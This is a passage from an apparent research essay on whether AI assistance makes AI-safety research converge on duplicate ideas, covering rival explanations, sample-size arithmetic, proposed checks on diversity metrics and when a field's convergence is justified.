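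A shared benchmark makes one question easy to study. If fifty papers try to improve the same score, the reason may be that researchers have a good measuring tool rather than that they lack imagination. Sorting papers separately by question and method helps distinguish these explanations, because a benchmark should concentrate the questions much more than the methods.

Interest in a surprising result can also produce a cluster of similar work quickly, even if AI plays no part. Emergent misalignment, for example, is the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. Arb Research calls it a new agenda that quickly led to a stream of work, and lists 17 outputs in its 2025 edition.

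New models are the hardest rival cause to rule out, because a release gives researchers both a better assistant and a new system to study. If the share of near-duplicates rises three months later, the timing fits both explanations. The analyst could compare researchers who only studied the new model with those who also used it to develop ideas. They could also look at theoretical work that doesn't depend on any particular model, since a new object of study should affect it less than a new assistant would.

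### How many papers the test needs

Suppose 10% of unassisted papers and 15% of AI-assisted papers are near-duplicates. By convention, a study should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. It should also have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of papers needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

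Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and error rate. The result is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or 683. A slightly more exact formula gives 686, so the study needs about 690 papers per group.

That assumes the analyst knows which papers are AI-assisted. If only 80% of the papers in each group have the right label, the apparent rates are

- unassisted group: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 15% = 11%
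- AI-assisted group: 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 10% = 14%

The labelling errors shrink the measured difference from 5 points to 3, which raises the number of papers needed to about 1,900 per group. Even modest errors increase that number greatly, because it is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

The total of 3,800 is more than the 2,874 safety papers that Roytburg and Miller found in almost six years of conferences, and some of those papers predate capable language models. Arb Research's review contains 800 links. If the field produced that many usable works in the first year and grew by 20% a year, collecting 3,800 would take more than three and a half years, and half of them would have to be unassisted.

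Unassisted papers may soon be scarce, and adding more AI-assisted papers can only partly make up for the shortage. With perfect labels and 400 unassisted papers, the study would need about 2,500 assisted ones. With fewer than about 345 unassisted papers, no number of assisted ones would be enough.

Difference-in-differences needs even more papers, because it compares four groups and each adds random error. If the rate is 10% in three of the groups and 15% among adopters afterwards, detecting the difference takes about 1,250 papers per group, or 5,000 in total, even with perfect labels. Papers by the same team are also more alike than papers by different teams. If each team contributes five papers whose results have a correlation of 0.1, every sample has to be 40% larger.

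A study of alignment research could detect a large effect but would probably miss a moderate one. Detecting a doubling from 10% to 20% takes about 200 papers per group if all the labels are right, and about 550 if 80% are. A smaller study that found no significant difference would be only weak evidence that AI has no effect, so its report should state the smallest effect it could have detected.

### Two proposed checks on the metric

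Both of the following checks are proposals. They would show whether a metric responds to real repetition and whether it ignores changes in style.

The first way to check a metric is to plant known duplicates in a set of 1,000 real ideas, by replacing 50 of them with disguised copies of 50 others. Some copies should only change the wording, while others should also add a small extension, since search tools often miss those. People who don't know which ideas are copies should confirm that the pairs match. The set now contains 50 more repeats, and a metric meant to measure duplication should show the increase.

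Mean pairwise distance would fail. A set of 1,000 ideas has 499,500 pairs, and only 50 of them would drop to a distance of about zero. If the average distance was 0.40, it would fall by about 0.00004, too little to notice. The metric may still detect a whole field drifting towards one topic, but a stable mean distance can't show that researchers aren't repeating one another.

Planting different numbers of copies, say 50, 100 and 150, would also show how many copies a given change in the metric corresponds to. If a duplicate detector finds 35 of every 50 copies and makes no false matches, true duplicate rates of 10% and 15% would be measured as 7% and 10.5%. The study would then need about 1,020 papers per group, instead of 690, to detect the difference.

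The analyst can also delete an approach. Arb Research lists six outputs on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a judge can more easily spot false claims. Removing all six changes the chance that two random outputs share a heading from 2.26% to 2.29%, so a metric based on that chance would not reveal the loss of an entire approach.

The second check changes the style of abstracts while keeping their ideas the same. The tester takes abstracts from 2019 to 2021, before researchers had capable chatbots, and has a current model polish them, as authors now do. People should then confirm that each polished abstract still describes the same idea. Because the ideas can't have narrowed, any fall in measured diversity is a false alarm.

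The size of the drop that polishing causes matters more than whether it causes one. Suppose polishing lowers the mean distance of the old papers from 0.40 to 0.38, and the mean distance in the actual literature has fallen from 0.40 to 0.37. If the two effects simply add, style could account for two-thirds of the decline. The study of grant proposals found almost no such effect when a model rewrote abstracts, but it used a different measure and different texts, so the check is worth repeating for each metric.

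It should also cover both groups in the main comparison. If the difference between AI-assisted and unassisted papers disappears when a model rewrites them all in one neutral style, people have to read both the original and rewritten versions to rule out the possibility that the rewriting removed content.

### When convergence is justified

A field may narrow because researchers have learned which approach works. If ten methods for detecting deception are run on the same tests and one is clearly better, most researchers should stop working on the other nine. Near-duplicates can also be valuable, since a deliberate replication repeats an idea to check it. The analyst should label replications separately and not count them as wasted effort.

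How far a field should concentrate depends partly on how much work a fair test takes. Suppose ten teams can choose among ten approaches. The most promising one has a 30% chance of working, and the others each have a 10% chance, all independent. If one team is enough to test an approach, putting all ten on the most promising one gives a 30% chance of finding something that works, while spreading them out gives a 73% chance. If a fair test takes five teams, the field can test only two approaches, and spreading out gives a 37% chance, which is still better than 30% but by much less. If a fair test takes all ten teams, they should all work on the most promising approach.

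The history of abandoned approaches can help distinguish justified convergence from neglect. For each approach that shrank, the analyst could record whether anyone had tested it against a stated standard, what the result was, and whether researchers left before or after the result appeared. Suppose 12 approaches disappear in three years. The field has probably learned something if ten of them failed a reasonable test first, but researchers have probably neglected ideas that might have worked if nine were dropped untested.

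The evidence will be incomplete, because people rarely announce publicly that they have given up on an agenda. Arb Research lists agendas known to be inactive under one heading and organizations without public output that year under another, and it asked many of the researchers concerned whether it had missed anything. An analyst could also ask why researchers stopped, because a count of papers doesn't distinguish between a lack of money, a failed experiment and a colleague's move to another job.

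An approach can win on a benchmark just because it suits that benchmark, and agents that run hundreds of experiments against the same score will find such approaches quickly. The case for converging on a method is stronger if the method also does well on new problems that nobody used to develop it.

Some approaches have no agreed test. For example, Arb Research's list includes agent foundations, which tries to define concepts such as agency mathematically, and it is unclear what experiment would show that this work had failed. If researchers leave it because AI agents can't make measurable progress on it, they are leaving because the work is hard to score, not because of evidence against it. To detect this, the analyst could sort approaches by how easily a computer can score them before checking which ones shrank. If researchers who use AI abandon the hard-to-score approaches faster than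 other researchers do, and no new results explain the difference, that would be fairly strong evidence of neglect.
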